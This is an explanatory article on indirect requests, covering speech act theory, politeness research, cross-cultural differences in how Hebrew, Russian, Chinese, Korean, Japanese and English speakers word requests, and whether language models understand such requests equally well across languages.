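# Do Language Models Understand Indirect Requests Equally Well Across Languages and Cultures?

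## What an indirect request is and how a listener understands one

When a guest says "It's cold in here" to a host sitting next to an open window, the guest is asking the host to close it. The same sentence is only a remark when one tourist says it to another inside a cave. Linguists call the guest's use an indirect request, because the speaker wants the listener to do something but the words literally mean something else, usually a question or a statement. Languages differ in when and how their speakers make indirect requests. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, now receive them in many languages, and researchers disagree about whether the models understand them equally well whoever is speaking. The answer depends on what understanding an indirect request involves, which philosophers and psychologists worked out for human listeners long before language models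 existed.

### From question to request

Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use sentences, starts from the speech act, something a speaker does by speaking, such as promising, warning, asking or requesting. The philosopher J. L. Austin made the idea central in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). A speech act has a content and a force, which is what the speaker does with that content. *Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with three sentences that share one content, that the door is shut. A speaker asserts it with "The door is shut", asks whether it is true with "Is the door shut?" and orders somebody to make it true with "Shut the door!"

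English has a sentence type for each of these jobs, so grammar is a strong clue to force but does not determine it. If it did, "Can you pass the salt?" would only be a question about the listener's ability, and "Yes" would be a complete reply.

The American philosopher John Searle took up this problem in *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975, reprinted in 1979). On his account, the speaker performs two acts at once, making a request by asking a question. A set of conditions that any request has to meet connects the two acts. The listener must be able to do the thing, the thing must lie in the future, and the speaker must want it done. Many English request forms mention one of these conditions, as Ruytenbeek illustrates in *Indirectness* (2024), a survey of the field. "Can you shut the door?" is about the listener's ability, "You will shut the door" is about a future act, and "I would like you to shut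 the door" is about the speaker's wish.

Searle then reconstructed the listener's reasoning in ten steps. Suppose Maria says "Can you pass the salt?" to Tom at dinner.

1. Maria has asked Tom whether he is able to pass the salt.
2. Tom assumes that she is cooperating in the conversation, so her question has some point.
3. Nothing about the dinner suggests that she takes an interest in his salt-passing ability for its own sake.
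4. She almost certainly knows already that the answer is yes.
5. So she probably means something beyond the question, and Tom has to find out what.
6. Tom knows that a request makes sense only if the listener is able to carry it out.
7. A "yes" to Maria's question would establish exactly that for a request to pass the salt.
8. People at dinner use salt and hand it to each other.
9. Maria has therefore alluded to a condition for a request that she very likely wants him to fulfil.
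10. Since no other point is plausible, Tom concludes that she is asking him for the salt.

By step 5, Tom has learned only that the literal reading is not enough. In the remaining steps, he works out which request Maria is making. Several of the steps are facts about the setting, and the conclusion can fail if one of them changes. When a physiotherapist asks a patient with an injured shoulder "Can you reach that shelf?", she is interested in the patient's ability and does not already know the answer, so the reasoning stops at step 3 and the patient takes the question literally. Even at the dinner table, the conclusion in step 10 is only the best available explanation of what Maria said.

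Some philosophers doubt that an indirect request involves two acts. Rod Bertolet argued in 1994 that "Can you pass the salt?" is only a question that happens to function as a request. *On Indirect Speech Acts and Linguistic Communication* (McGowan et al., 2009) defends Searle's view against him. Maria should get the salt on either view, so the dispute makes little practical difference in easy cases, though it makes more in doubtful ones.

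### Routine forms and hints

Searle offered the ten steps as a rational reconstruction, not as psychology, and hardly anybody at a dinner table seems to go through them. Other researchers nonetheless used the sequence to make a psychological prediction. They reasoned that a listener must understand the literal question before reaching the request, which should take extra time.

Two experiments provide evidence against the prediction. In a 1979 experiment that Ruytenbeek describes, Raymond Gibbs had people read sentences such as "Must you open the window?" and judge whether a second sentence paraphrased them. Without context, people were quicker to accept the literal paraphrase. After a short story that made the request reading natural, they were quicker to accept "Do not open the window". In a later French experiment, Ruytenbeek and colleagues (2017) showed people a grid of coloured shapes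 above a yes and a no button, and played them sentences such as "Can you move the red circle to the left of the yellow rectangle?" Participants could click "yes" or move the circle. Those who moved it did not look at the "yes" button beforehand, which suggests that they had not first interpreted the sentence as a question.

The usual explanation is that English speakers have asked for things with "Can you ...?" so often that listeners now recognize the request by habit, without making the full inference that was once needed. A conventionally indirect request is one in a form that speakers of the language routinely use for asking. The habit depends on wording as well as meaning. "Are you able to pass the salt?" has the same literal meaning as "Can you pass the salt?" but is a much less natural way to ask for the salt. In the French study, too, people took "Can you ...?" as a request more often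 than "Is it possible to ...?"

The best evidence on how listeners respond to different wordings comes from telephone experiments that the psychologist Herbert Clark reported in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979). A caller made one request to each of 950 merchants around San Francisco and wrote down the reply. In the first experiment, every request was for the shop's closing time, and she used each wording with 30 merchants.

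| What the caller said | Answered only the literal question | Answered it and gave the time | Just gave the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 23% | 70% |
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| "I was wondering whether you close before seven tonight?" | 3% | 60% | 37% |

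When the request began with "Could you", none of the merchants confirmed that he could. Seven merchants did respond to the literal part of "Would you mind", and six of them said yes and then told her the time. Taken literally, "yes" meant that they minded telling her, so they had evidently understood the question as a request for consent.

"Do you close before seven?" is different because English has no rule of thumb that turns it into a request for the closing time. Clark proposed that a listener estimates two probabilities: *q*, that the speaker seriously wants the literal question answered, and *r*, that she is also making the request. In his model the listener answers only the literal question with probability *q*(1 − *r*), responds to both the question and the request with probability *qr*, and responds only to the request with probability 1 − *q*. Fitting the model to the replies gives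 *q* = 0.72 and *r* = 0.81 for "Do you close before seven?" and *q* = 0 and *r* = 1 for "Could you". Two free parameters can always fit three percentages that sum to 100, so the fit is not evidence for the model. How *q* and *r* change between wordings is more informative, but in this first experiment the routine forms also named the desired act more fully and had more obvious literal answers. Clark later separated these influences by asking bank clerks for the interest rate on a savings account, with 50 clerks for each wording. The literal question was answered by 16% of clerks after "Can you tell me" and 34% after "Are you able to tell me", though the two questions have the same literal meaning.

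A hint has no conventional asking form, so the listener must work out the request from the situation. A guest who says "It's cold in here" mentions neither the window nor anyone who might close it. To hear this as a request, the host has to notice that the window is open, connect it with the cold, realise that the guest is uncomfortable, and see that he is the one who can do something about it. If any of these facts were missing, the sentence would only be a remark about the temperature.

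It is not settled whether this extra work shows up in the brain. Ruytenbeek reports that van Ackeren and colleagues (2012) found more activity in brain regions used for thinking about other minds when remarks such as "It is very hot here" were meant as requests, and that Tromp and colleagues (2016) found that listeners' pupils widened in response to requests. Both studies compared requests with plain statements, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of speech act. Coulson and Lovett (2010) recorded brain responses to "My soup is too cold to eat" that they interpreted as a sign of *less* effort when the remark was a request. The request may have been the more natural thing to say in their stories.

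### The directness scale

The most widely used scale for comparing requests across languages comes from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP), a study of requests and apologies that Shoshana Blum-Kulka and her colleagues carried out in the 1980s. The scale ranks requests by how openly their wording shows that they are requests, using nine categories grouped into three levels.

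A speaker who wants a window closed can ask at three levels of directness. At the direct level, she says "Close the window". The imperative marks the sentence as a request, and the words name the act. At the conventionally indirect level, she says "Can you close the window?" The words still name the act, but the listener has to know that this form is used to make requests. At the level of hints, she says "It's cold in here", and the listener has to infer both that she is making a request and what she wants done. Some hints, such as "That window is still open", leave less to guess.

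One critic of the scale, Ruytenbeek, accepts that an imperative should be easier to recognise as a request than a remark about the cold. But he sees no clear reason to rank a question about ability as more or less direct than a statement of what the speaker wants, and he complains that the people who built such rankings rarely stated their criteria. He also thinks that mentioning an unpleasant state of affairs is itself a conventional way of asking. If he is right, the upper two levels of indirectness are less distinct than they appear, and a sentence that works as a hint in one language may be close to a stock formula in another. The three levels are still useful for sorting test items, as long as someone who knows the language does the sorting.

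### Why people do not just ask

The best-known explanation of indirectness is the politeness theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson first set out in 1978. Its central concept is face, the public self-image that everybody wants to maintain. Face includes the wish for other people's approval and the wish to act without interference. A request goes against the second wish because it pushes the listener to do something he had not chosen to do. A speaker who asks "Can you ...?" gives the listener a way to refuse, or at least appears to.

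Brown and Levinson expressed the seriousness of such a threat as a sum:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and listener, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is how large an imposition the request is in their culture. The larger the total, *W*, the more cautious the speaker should be. She moves from a bare imperative to friendly or deferential wording, which includes conventionally indirect requests, then to hints, and at the extreme she says nothing.

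The numbers in this example are invented, and each factor runs from 1 to 5. An office worker wants the colleague at the next desk to close a window. They know each other well, neither outranks the other, and the favour is trivial, so *W* = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and "Close the window, will you?" is fine. If she wants the same colleague to take over her weekend shift, the imposition rises to 4 and *W* to 6, and she might add a hedge, a word or phrase that softens the request: "Could you *possibly* do Saturday?" If the person next to the open window is instead the company's director, whom she has never met, the favour is still trivial, but *W* = 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. She may hint by saying that it is a little chilly today, or she may put on a coat instead of asking.

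Nobody has a unit for measuring these quantities, so the sum can do little more than rank cases. The link between indirectness and politeness is also weaker than the theory implies. Several studies in Ruytenbeek's survey, including Blum-Kulka (1987), found that people do not reliably judge indirect requests to be more polite than direct ones. An obscure hint can even be rude, because the listener has to work out what the speaker wants. Speakers also have other motives for hinting. Someone who offers a bribe wants to be able to deny it afterwards, and close friends may leave things unsaid because they enjoy being understood.

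A listener can still use what survives these objections by reasoning backwards from the remark to the request. If a junior employee tells the director that the room is chilly, the gap in rank gives him reason to suspect a request, since she would be unlikely to give him an order. But this works only if the listener knows who is speaking to whom and correctly judges how much social distance and rank matter where the speaker comes from.

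### Two ways to get it wrong

A listener can misunderstand a speaker in two opposite ways. In a literal error, the listener takes an indirect request at face value and misses it. For example, a guest says "It's cold in here" to get the host to close the window, and the host only agrees. In over-reading, the listener hears a request that the speaker did not intend, as when the host closes the window although the guest was only talking about the weather.

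Competent adults sometimes take a hint and sometimes answer only the literal question. In Clark's second experiment, a caller who wanted to know the price of a bottle of whiskey asked 100 liquor merchants whether it cost more than a certain amount. Although the question was routine in their trade, 22 of them answered only yes or no. A fair test of hints should therefore compare a model's responses with those of native speakers on the same items, rather than expect a perfect score.

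Over-reading is harder to identify because somebody has to decide what the speaker meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who hears "Do you intend to quit?" as a suggestion to quit. The person asking probably hopes the smoker will quit, but on one view that hope does not make the question a suggestion, so the smoker has over-read it. McGowan and colleagues set conditions for communication under which the question would count as a suggestion. Since philosophers can disagree about such a case even in their own language, a test writer should be slow to mark either reading wrong.

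The two errors also trade off against each other. On Clark's account, the listener has only a probability that a request was intended, and must decide how high it has to be before he acts. If he acts on slight suspicion, he will miss few requests but over-read many remarks, and if he waits for near certainty, the reverse will happen. A test that contains only requests cannot measure over-reading. To use invented numbers again, a test might mix 50 indirect requests with 50 innocent remarks. A listener who treats every sentence as a request recovers all 50 requests but over-reads all 50 remarks, while a more sensible listener recovers 45 requests and over-reads 5 remarks. If only the requests were scored, the first listener would do better. Comparisons between languages have the same weakness when they score only requests, because a model could recover 45 of 50 requests in each of two languages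 without understanding them equally well, if it over-read 5 remarks in one and 25 in the other.

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next. Post-training is further training that makes it follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If the model can act for its user, such as by booking a table or deleting a file, taking an indirect request literally leaves the task undone, and mistaking an ordinary remark for a request can cause an action that nobody wanted.

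## How languages differ in the wording of requests

Other languages have their own routine forms for requests, as English has "Can you ...?" A routine request in one language may sound like a genuine question when translated word for word, and wording that is polite in one language can seem bossy in another. Linguists have compared requests across languages since the late 1970s, mostly with written questionnaires.

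### The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project

The best-known comparison is the CCSARP, the project behind the directness scale. Its researchers published their main results in 1989. House and Kádár, in *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics*, credit the project with the first systematic method for comparing speech acts across languages, but House was one of its researchers and so is not a neutral judge. Grzega and Schöner (2008) write that the project covered eight cultures. The participants spoke American, Australian or British English, Canadian French, Danish, German, Hebrew or Argentinian Spanish.

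The project used a discourse completion test, a written dialogue with one line missing. Blum-Kulka had first used such tests to compare native speakers of Hebrew with learners. In one of the project's items, a student named Larry has left the kitchen of his shared flat in a mess after a party. His flatmate John says that friends are coming to dinner and that he, John, will have to start cooking soon. The participant writes John's next line, to which Larry answers that he will get to work on it right away. In other items, a student wants to borrow lecture notes, or a police officer wants a driver to move a car. Every language group answers the same items, so differences between the groups should reflect language and culture.

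Suppose a participant writes "Larry, could you clean up the kitchen? They'll be here at seven." The coders set aside the name, which only gets Larry's attention, and the second sentence, which gives a reason for the request. The rest is the head act, the part that would be a request by itself, and the coders assign it to one of the scale's nine categories. They also note any hedges and whether the head act mentions the speaker's action or the listener's. Indiana University's teaching page *Requests* illustrates this difference with "Can I borrow your notes?" and "Can you loan me your notes?"

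The project counts "I want you to move your car" as direct, along with imperatives and statements of obligation such as "You'll have to move your car". The "I want you to" form would be indirect under Searle's definition, so this coding decision affects the totals.

*Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research* (Rose, 1992) reports that conventionally indirect requests were the most common type in all the languages studied and hints the rarest. Their share varied. According to a blog post on the literature, *request strategies across languages* (2013), conventionally indirect requests made up over half of the total in Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish and much more than that in Australian English. Australian English was the least direct of the languages compared, according to *Australian English Requests*, a page from CARLA, a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota,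 which draws on the project's first report (Blum-Kulka and Olshtain, 1984). Conventionally indirect requests and hints together made up 90% of the Australian requests, and the remaining 10% or so were direct. Most of the Australian requests began with "could you", "would you" or "would you mind". Australians also hedged more than speakers of Hebrew, Canadian French or Argentinian Spanish, with sentences such as "I was wondering if you could possibly present your paper next week". CARLA adds that these differences do not make Australians more polite.

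Two languages can also agree on conventional indirectness and still use different conventions. After questions about the listener, English and French speakers most often choose a request about themselves, on the model of "Could I borrow your notes?" The second choice in Hebrew, as *request strategies across languages* reports, is an impersonal construction with *efshar*, "possible":

- *Efshar lisgor et ha-ḥalon?*
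- possible / to close / (object marker) / the window
- "Could you close the window?"

Ruytenbeek's experiment showed that French speakers are less likely to hear a request in "Is it possible to ...?" than in "Can you ...?" Hebrew speakers use "Is it possible to ...?" for requests all the time. A listener who brought the French habit to Hebrew would be too likely to take a request to close the window literally, answering "Yes, it's possible" and leaving the window open.

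### What a written answer leaves out

The agreement among the eight groups is weaker evidence of a universal habit than it seems because, as Rose points out, the project concentrated on Western languages and relied on questionnaires. Japanese has a reputation for vague requests that leave much for the listener to infer, so studying it would have been a better way to look for a language in which people mostly hint.

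The questionnaire also makes hints less likely. In real life John might mention the dinner guests, look at the dirty plates and wait for Larry to offer, then ask more openly if he didn't. On the questionnaire John has one line and no tone of voice. He cannot stay silent, although politeness theory treats silence as an option. The questionnaire also prints Larry's agreement in advance, and Grzega and Schöner doubt that people write natural dialogue when the test supplies the other person's reaction. They add that each participant writes only the most typical answer they think of, so a researcher may mistake a difference between two typical answers for a difference between two cultures' whole repertoires.

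Recordings and other collections of real language use can give different results. *Directness vs. indirectness*, a comparison of Spanish and French requests in informal and educational settings, reports that direct requests are among the most frequent in both languages. The project had found that conventional indirectness was most common in Argentinian Spanish and Canadian French. The difference may come partly from the method, since people may write more carefully than they speak, but the regions and settings also differ.

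A less visible problem is that participants from different cultures can read the same questionnaire item as different social situations. The linguist Helen Spencer-Oatey notes in *Culturally Speaking* that the CCSARP researchers did not in practice separate social distance from power, because the two go together in many cultures. In her own 1997 study of tutors and postgraduate students, the more power British participants thought the tutor had, the more distant they thought the relationship was. There was no such link among Chinese participants. When an item has a student ask a tutor for a favour, many British participants will therefore imagine a distant superior, while a Chinese participant may imagine a close one. If the two then write different requests, part of the reason could be that they imagined different relationships. Researchers also disagree about who has power. One team classified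 a driver and a passenger as unequal, while another classified a taxi driver and a passenger as equals.

Other methods also have weaknesses. Some researchers have people rate ready-made sentences, which limits the answers to the sentences on the list. Grzega and Schöner instead asked language students, linguists and journalists to explain to an imagined foreigner what people in their country would and would not say. This reveals more of the ways people ask, but it records what informants believe about their community, and they may be wrong about how often people use each one. The questionnaire results are good evidence of which forms count as normal ways to ask in a language, but much poorer evidence of how often people hint.

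### When English is the more indirect language

In several comparisons, English speakers make requests more indirectly than speakers of other languages, though they sometimes think of indirectness as a habit of other people, especially in East Asia. Ogiermann (2009), in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, compared requests in English, German, Polish and Russian. She used a discourse completion test with a single scenario that had appeared in many earlier studies, which let her compare her results with theirs. Conventionally indirect requests are the most frequent type in English and German. Earlier writers had treated direct requests as central in Polish and Russian and argued that questions can serve as requests only within limits. Anna Wierzbicka, for instance, argued in 1985 that the English preference for phrasing requests as questions is peculiar to English-speaking culture.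 Ogiermann's scenario was a demanding test of that view, because speakers of other languages had mostly made conventionally indirect requests in it. She concluded that the four cultures interpret the relationship between indirectness and politeness differently, and that each language has its own preferred hedges.

Two ordinary Russian ways to ask a fellow student for notes show what this can mean for a listener.

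- *Daj, pozhalujsta, konspekt.*
- give / please / notes
- *Ty ne mog by dat' mne konspekt?*
- you / not / could / give / me / notes

The first Russian sentence is an imperative with "please", which friends can use without giving offence, but its English translation, "Give me your notes, please", sounds bossy, like a teacher talking to a pupil. The negative in the second sentence makes the request more tentative, but the closest English equivalent, "Couldn't you give me your notes?", sounds like a complaint that the listener should have done so already.

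House and Kádár open their book with a similar pair. Beside "Can you open the window?" they put a Chinese request:

- *Bang wo dakai chuanghu.*
- help / me / open / window

The Chinese request that translates literally as "Help me open the window" is grammatically an imperative. The literal translation can also mislead, because in English it suggests that the speaker is struggling with the window and wants help. In Chinese, *bang wo* ("help me") often just means that the listener would be doing the speaker a favour, so the sentence amounts to "Open the window for me, would you?" Before anyone concludes that Chinese is more direct than English, House and Kádár want evidence that this request and its English counterpart are comparable, including evidence that both are routine among their speakers.

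Whether a speaker seems direct also depends on what the listener is used to. Spencer-Oatey notes that the British can seem indirect to Germans and Poles but direct to Chinese and Japanese speakers. The Chinese imperative above would be hard to fit into a ranking of whole nations from direct to indirect, and so would the differences she describes. In her experience, Chinese speakers comment much more bluntly than British speakers on the appearance of people they know, but are often much more indirect at work, especially with superiors and people they hardly know.

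In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas called misunderstandings of this kind cross-cultural pragmatic failure and divided them into two types. A pragmalinguistic failure comes from wording, as when a listener does not know that *efshar* questions are requests. A sociopragmatic failure comes from different judgements about the situation, such as how big a favour a lift home is. Pragmalinguistic failures are easier to fix, because a learner can memorise a phrase.

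Both types can make a plain request seem more insistent than it is. Abbaschian's *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an invented example in which one AI assistant writes a letter to a defence ministry and the ministry's own assistant summarises it for the minister. The minister notices that the summary contains no hedges and concludes that the matter is urgent, but the hedges are missing only because the text is a summary. A reader with English habits could similarly read anger or haste into a message from a Polish or Chinese colleague whose language needs fewer hedges in such a request.

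### The most indirect request is not the most polite

In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Blum-Kulka found that the most indirect requests were not the most polite. Israeli and American participants read a description of a situation and compared different wordings of a request. They rated hints as by far the most indirect, with a mean of 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. Conventionally indirect requests scored only 3.0 and 2.7, close to the direct end of the scale, yet both groups judged them the most polite. Direct requests came across as impolite, and the much greater indirectness of hints did not make them more polite. This suggests that people are not indirect only to be polite.

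Blum-Kulka's explanation is that a hint spares listeners an open demand but imposes on them by making them work out what the speaker wants. "Can you open the window?" avoids both impositions because it is worded as a question, yet listeners immediately understand it as a request. Hints lack this quality, which she calls "pragmatic clarity".

The setting contributes a good deal to that clarity. In another experiment, participants saw sentences such as "Can you open the window?" without context and had to say whether each was a request, a real question, or possibly both. In both English and Hebrew, half said it could be both. When the sentence contained "please", they all called it a request. "Please" is therefore strong evidence of a request in these languages, and adding it to every test item removes much of the difficulty.

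Americans rated hints as more polite than Israelis did. Blum-Kulka relates this to the Israeli ideal of *dugri* speech, straight talk that people associate with sincerity and solidarity. Someone who speaks *dugri* openly sets aside concern for face, and a listener who shares the ideal may take that as a sign of trust. Blum-Kulka leaves open how much pragmatic clarity matters in other cultures. The weaker version of her argument is that cultures give it different weights, and the stronger is that every culture considers it part of politeness to spare the listener unnecessary inference. Data from two languages cannot settle which version is right, especially since both groups preferred conventional indirectness.

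Korean partly fits the stronger version, but it also differs from what one would expect from the English and Hebrew ratings. Kyong-Ae Yu applied Blum-Kulka's method to Korean and found no significant correlation between politeness and the use of hints or suggestions. However, Koreans judged some direct requests to be polite, namely statements of what the speaker wants and sentences that openly name the act, such as "I ask you to ...".

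Such ratings depend on which word the questionnaire uses. Kim and Brown (2024) point out that each language has its own words for politeness, respect and kindness, and that their meanings may not match across languages. If the Korean word for "polite" is closer to "respectful towards seniors" than the English word is, Korean participants have answered a slightly different question, and it would be unsafe to compare the size of their ratings with English ones. This matters less for Yu's result, which concerns how the forms rank within Korean.

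### Respect in the form of the verb

Koreans can treat a direct request as polite because their language also expresses respect through honorifics, which include certain verb forms, nouns and titles. Korean and Japanese speakers choose between verb forms according to who is listening, who the sentence is about and how formal the occasion is. They do this even in sentences that aren't requests. For example, a Japanese speaker can tell a friend that today is Saturday with *Kyō wa doyōbi da*, and tell a stranger or a superior the same thing with *Kyō wa doyōbi desu*.

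The Japanese linguist Sachiko Ide used such facts in 1989 to criticise politeness theory. Brown and Levinson describe politeness as a strategic choice, which Ide called volition. She argued that much of Japanese politeness is instead a matter of discernment (*wakimae*): the speaker recognises her place in relation to the listener and uses the form that it calls for. A student talking to her professor has to use respectful forms whether she is asking a large favour, a small one or none at all. If she leaves them out, she will usually seem rude or childish rather than friendlier.

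The next table shows where some illustrative requests with honorifics fall on the directness scale. The level refers only to the grammar of the sentence.

| Request | Word for word | Level | Suitable listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mun jom dada.* (Korean) | door / a little / close | Direct | A close friend |
| *Mun jom dada jullae?* (Korean) | door / a little / close / will you give? | Conventionally indirect | A close friend |
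| *Mun jom dada juseyo.* (Korean) | door / a little / close / give (honorific) | Direct | A stranger |
| *Mun jom dada jusigesseoyo?* (Korean) | door / a little / close / would you give? (honorific) | Conventionally indirect | A stranger or a superior |
| *Kochira ni o-namae o go-kinyū kudasai.* (Japanese) | here / your name (honorific) / fill in (honorific) / give (honorific) | Direct | A customer |

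All four Korean sentences ask someone to close the door. *Jom*, literally "a little", is a hedge, and the verb for "give" presents the action as a favour. The third sentence is an everyday courteous request, although it is an imperative. The second is a question, but its intimate verb ending would offend many strangers. A reader who equates politeness with indirectness would therefore wrongly choose the second when speaking to a stranger. A bank clerk can say the Japanese sentence to any customer, but the same reader would find it brusque. English has no equivalent of these endings, so translating the second and third sentences as "Will you close the door?" and "Close the door, please" reverses the impression that a Korean listener would get.

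Indirectness still matters in Korean requests. In *The role of linguistic indirectness and honorifics in achieving linguistic politeness*, Byon analysed requests that 50 native speakers wrote in a discourse completion test. The speakers adjusted honorifics and directness together to suit the social situation. The fourth sentence in the table combines an honorific with a question, which makes it safer to use with a professor than the third. Byon rejects a direct link between politeness and indirectness in Korean, but does not deny that Koreans use indirectness to be polite.

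His results also suggest a limit to Ide's distinction. Rank and relationship narrow the acceptable forms, but a speaker can still choose among them how direct to be. Even the honorifics leave room for choice, since people can drop them to show intimacy or overuse them to be sarcastic.

An honorific ending shows how the speaker sees their relationship with the listener, which an English sentence may leave open. This helps the listener judge whether a remark is a hint. An English translation would usually lose that clue.

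### High-context and low-context cultures

The most popular explanation of all these differences comes from the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall. In *Beyond Culture* (1976), he distinguished between high-context messages, where most of the information lies in the situation or in what the people involved already know, and low-context messages, where nearly all of it is in the words. Hall compared twins who grew up together, and need few words, with two lawyers in a courtroom, who have to spell things out. He then extended the distinction to whole cultures, placing Japan and China towards the high-context end and Germany, Switzerland and the United States towards the low-context end.

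Hall's distinction appeals to people who build tests for language models because it lets them turn a vague worry into a prediction. Much of the text that models learn from is in English. If English speakers put most of their meaning into words, a model trained on their text may not be good at inferring what a Korean or Japanese speaker leaves unsaid. The distinction also suggests which languages to test and why translated English items might be too easy.

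The research on requests supports this prediction only in part. In the CCSARP, 90% of Australian English requests were indirect, but this does not refute Hall, because nearly all of them were of the "could you" type, which names the desired act and is therefore quite explicit. The share of hints would be the proper test. Hints were rare in all the CCSARP languages, but these were Western languages, and the questionnaire also discouraged hinting. However, the Chinese "Help me open the window" and the Korean imperative with *juseyo* are as explicit as any English request, although both languages are supposed to be high-context. Speakers from high-context cultures evidently do not hint all the time, and a test made up only of Korean hints would misrepresent how Koreans ask for things.

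The more basic objection is that Hall's division treats cultures as uniform. House and Kádár want researchers to study both the culture of a whole society and the cultures of smaller groups within it, based on region, class, age, sex or profession. Spencer-Oatey's observations about Chinese speakers at work and among friends show that the same people can fall on both sides of the division in a single day. In *Politeness*, a comparison of East and West, Geoffrey Leech proposes that one general account covers polite behaviour in English, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, with different settings for each language. He warns that ethnic cultures vary internally and change over time.

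Hall's own example of the twins and the lawyers supports the same conclusion. All four could be Americans, but the twins share much more context than the lawyers do. A model shares very little context with any new user. The terms "high-context" and "low-context" are useful for describing a particular conversation, but applying them to whole languages gives too little information about which sentences are requests.

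### One language, two countries

People who share a language can still understand the same words differently. Grzega and Schöner insist on comparing nations instead of languages because Germans and Austrians talk differently, and they complain that linguists have neglected such differences. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) examines one such difference in English, though not in requests. It compares how British and American people understand five words that strengthen or weaken an adjective: "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely".

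In the first experiment, 23 British and 26 American participants read short scenes. In one, Amy thanks Lisa for some baking tips and says "You've been very helpful", and participants rate how helpful Amy found the tips. They also rated versions without words like "very", so that the researchers could calculate how much each word changed the rating. "Quite" strengthened adjectives less for the British than for the Americans, and "very" strengthened them more. Both differences were about 0.28 standard deviations (p = .023 and .032), and the other three words showed no reliable difference. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five words, but the overall test for a difference between the countries gave stronger evidence (p = .006).

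Politeness may explain the difference, if the British assume that people exaggerate or understate things out of courtesy. To test this, Machino and colleagues gave 39 other people the same scenes with a narrator describing the tips, so that nobody in the scene had a reason to be polite. The difference for "very" disappeared, but the one for "quite" remained. In a third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each remark was. British and American ratings were very similar, and the small differences between them did not help predict who understood the words differently (p = .60).

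The researchers then built a mathematical model of a speaker who chooses between possible remarks. Each remark has a utility:

*U* = *a* × informativeness + *b* × kindness − cost

Informativeness is how well the remark would lead a literal-minded listener to the truth. The weights *a* and *b* represent how much the speaker cares about being informative and being kind, and the cost represents the effort of adding a word. The speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher utility, and the listener infers from the remark what the speaker must have thought.

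A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the cost term matters. Lisa's tips were either excellent or fairly good, with equal probability. A literal listener thinks each is equally likely after hearing "helpful", and puts the chance of "excellent" at 80% after hearing "very helpful". With *a* set to 1 and kindness ignored, a listener who reasons about the speaker puts the chance of "excellent" at 68% after hearing "very helpful" if the extra word has no cost. If the word has a cost of 1, the figure rises to 74%, because a speaker would seldom add it for tips that were only fairly good. Two listeners can therefore agree on what "very" means but draw different conclusions if one of them thinks people use it more sparingly.

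Machino and colleagues compared several versions of the model using AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The version with no differences between the countries scored 22,530. Letting only the weight on kindness differ did not improve the score (22,532), but letting only the meaning of "quite" differ lowered it to 22,485, and letting everything differ lowered it to 22,448. The researchers concluded that both literal meanings and the model's costs differ between the countries. The evidence for meaning is stronger, because letting only costs differ barely improved the score (22,529), and BIC, a stricter measure, favours the version in which only "quite" differs.

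Even this small difference can affect how someone hears a request. The British participants gave "quite" a weaker reading only with negative words such as "concerned" and "difficult", which are common in complaints and hints. If a British manager tells an American colleague "I'm quite concerned about the deadline" as a gentle hint to work faster, the colleague may recognise the hint but think the manager is more worried than she is.

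## Three accounts of whether models misread some speakers more than others

On the convention account, a language model knows Korean or Persian but uses English-speaking habits to judge whether a speaker is asking for something. The American who misjudges "I'm quite concerned about the deadline" makes the same mistake, applying American habits to a British sentence despite knowing English. On the simpler coverage account, models miss requests in a language because they are weaker in that language generally. On the measurement account, nobody has yet shown that models miss more requests in one language than in another, because the tests are not comparable. Much of the evidence comes from research on opinions, exam questions and arithmetic, so it bears on requests only by analogy.

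### English habits in other languages

*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of translation between English and Japanese, states the convention account's premise that every language has requests and refusals but cultures word them differently. Foreign colleagues may therefore take a Japanese speaker's "maybe" for agreement, because they know what the word means but not that Japanese speakers may use it to say no.

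A model could acquire English habits in pretraining or post-training. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) argues that English makes up so much of the training data that models use it as a "first language" that dominates the others. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) attributes more of the effect to post-training. It argues that the raw text contains many cultures, but developers then concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics, and the model's behaviour shifts towards the dominant culture. So a model may have read many Korean conversations but still have learned from English-speaking raters what counts as a good reply.

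Some researchers make this argument about indirect speech itself. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes models that grasp the surface meaning of a Korean remark but miss the request. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) finds a "systemic bias toward Western-style directness" in how models handle Persian etiquette. *VakyArth* (2026) reports that models take South Asian soft refusals at face value.

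Other findings support the account, although they concern values or general cultural knowledge rather than indirect requests. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in four languages to imagine surveying people on various topics, and compared the answers with real surveys. Danish and Dutch were useful because each is spoken mainly in one country. A model's Danish answers should resemble those of Danes if its values came from its raw training text, and those of Americans if they came from English-language post-training. Of the six models, five gave answers closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

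Rystrøm and colleagues also found that, in all four languages, Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better as their language ability improved. OpenAI's models showed this pattern clearly only in English, and in Dutch the more able models matched local opinion worse. But the models answered repeated questions so inconsistently that consistency predicted the match better than language ability did. *CultureScope* (2025), which tested knowledge of Spanish and Chinese culture, likewise concludes that knowing the language is not enough, and that longer reasoning does not reliably make up for missing cultural knowledge.

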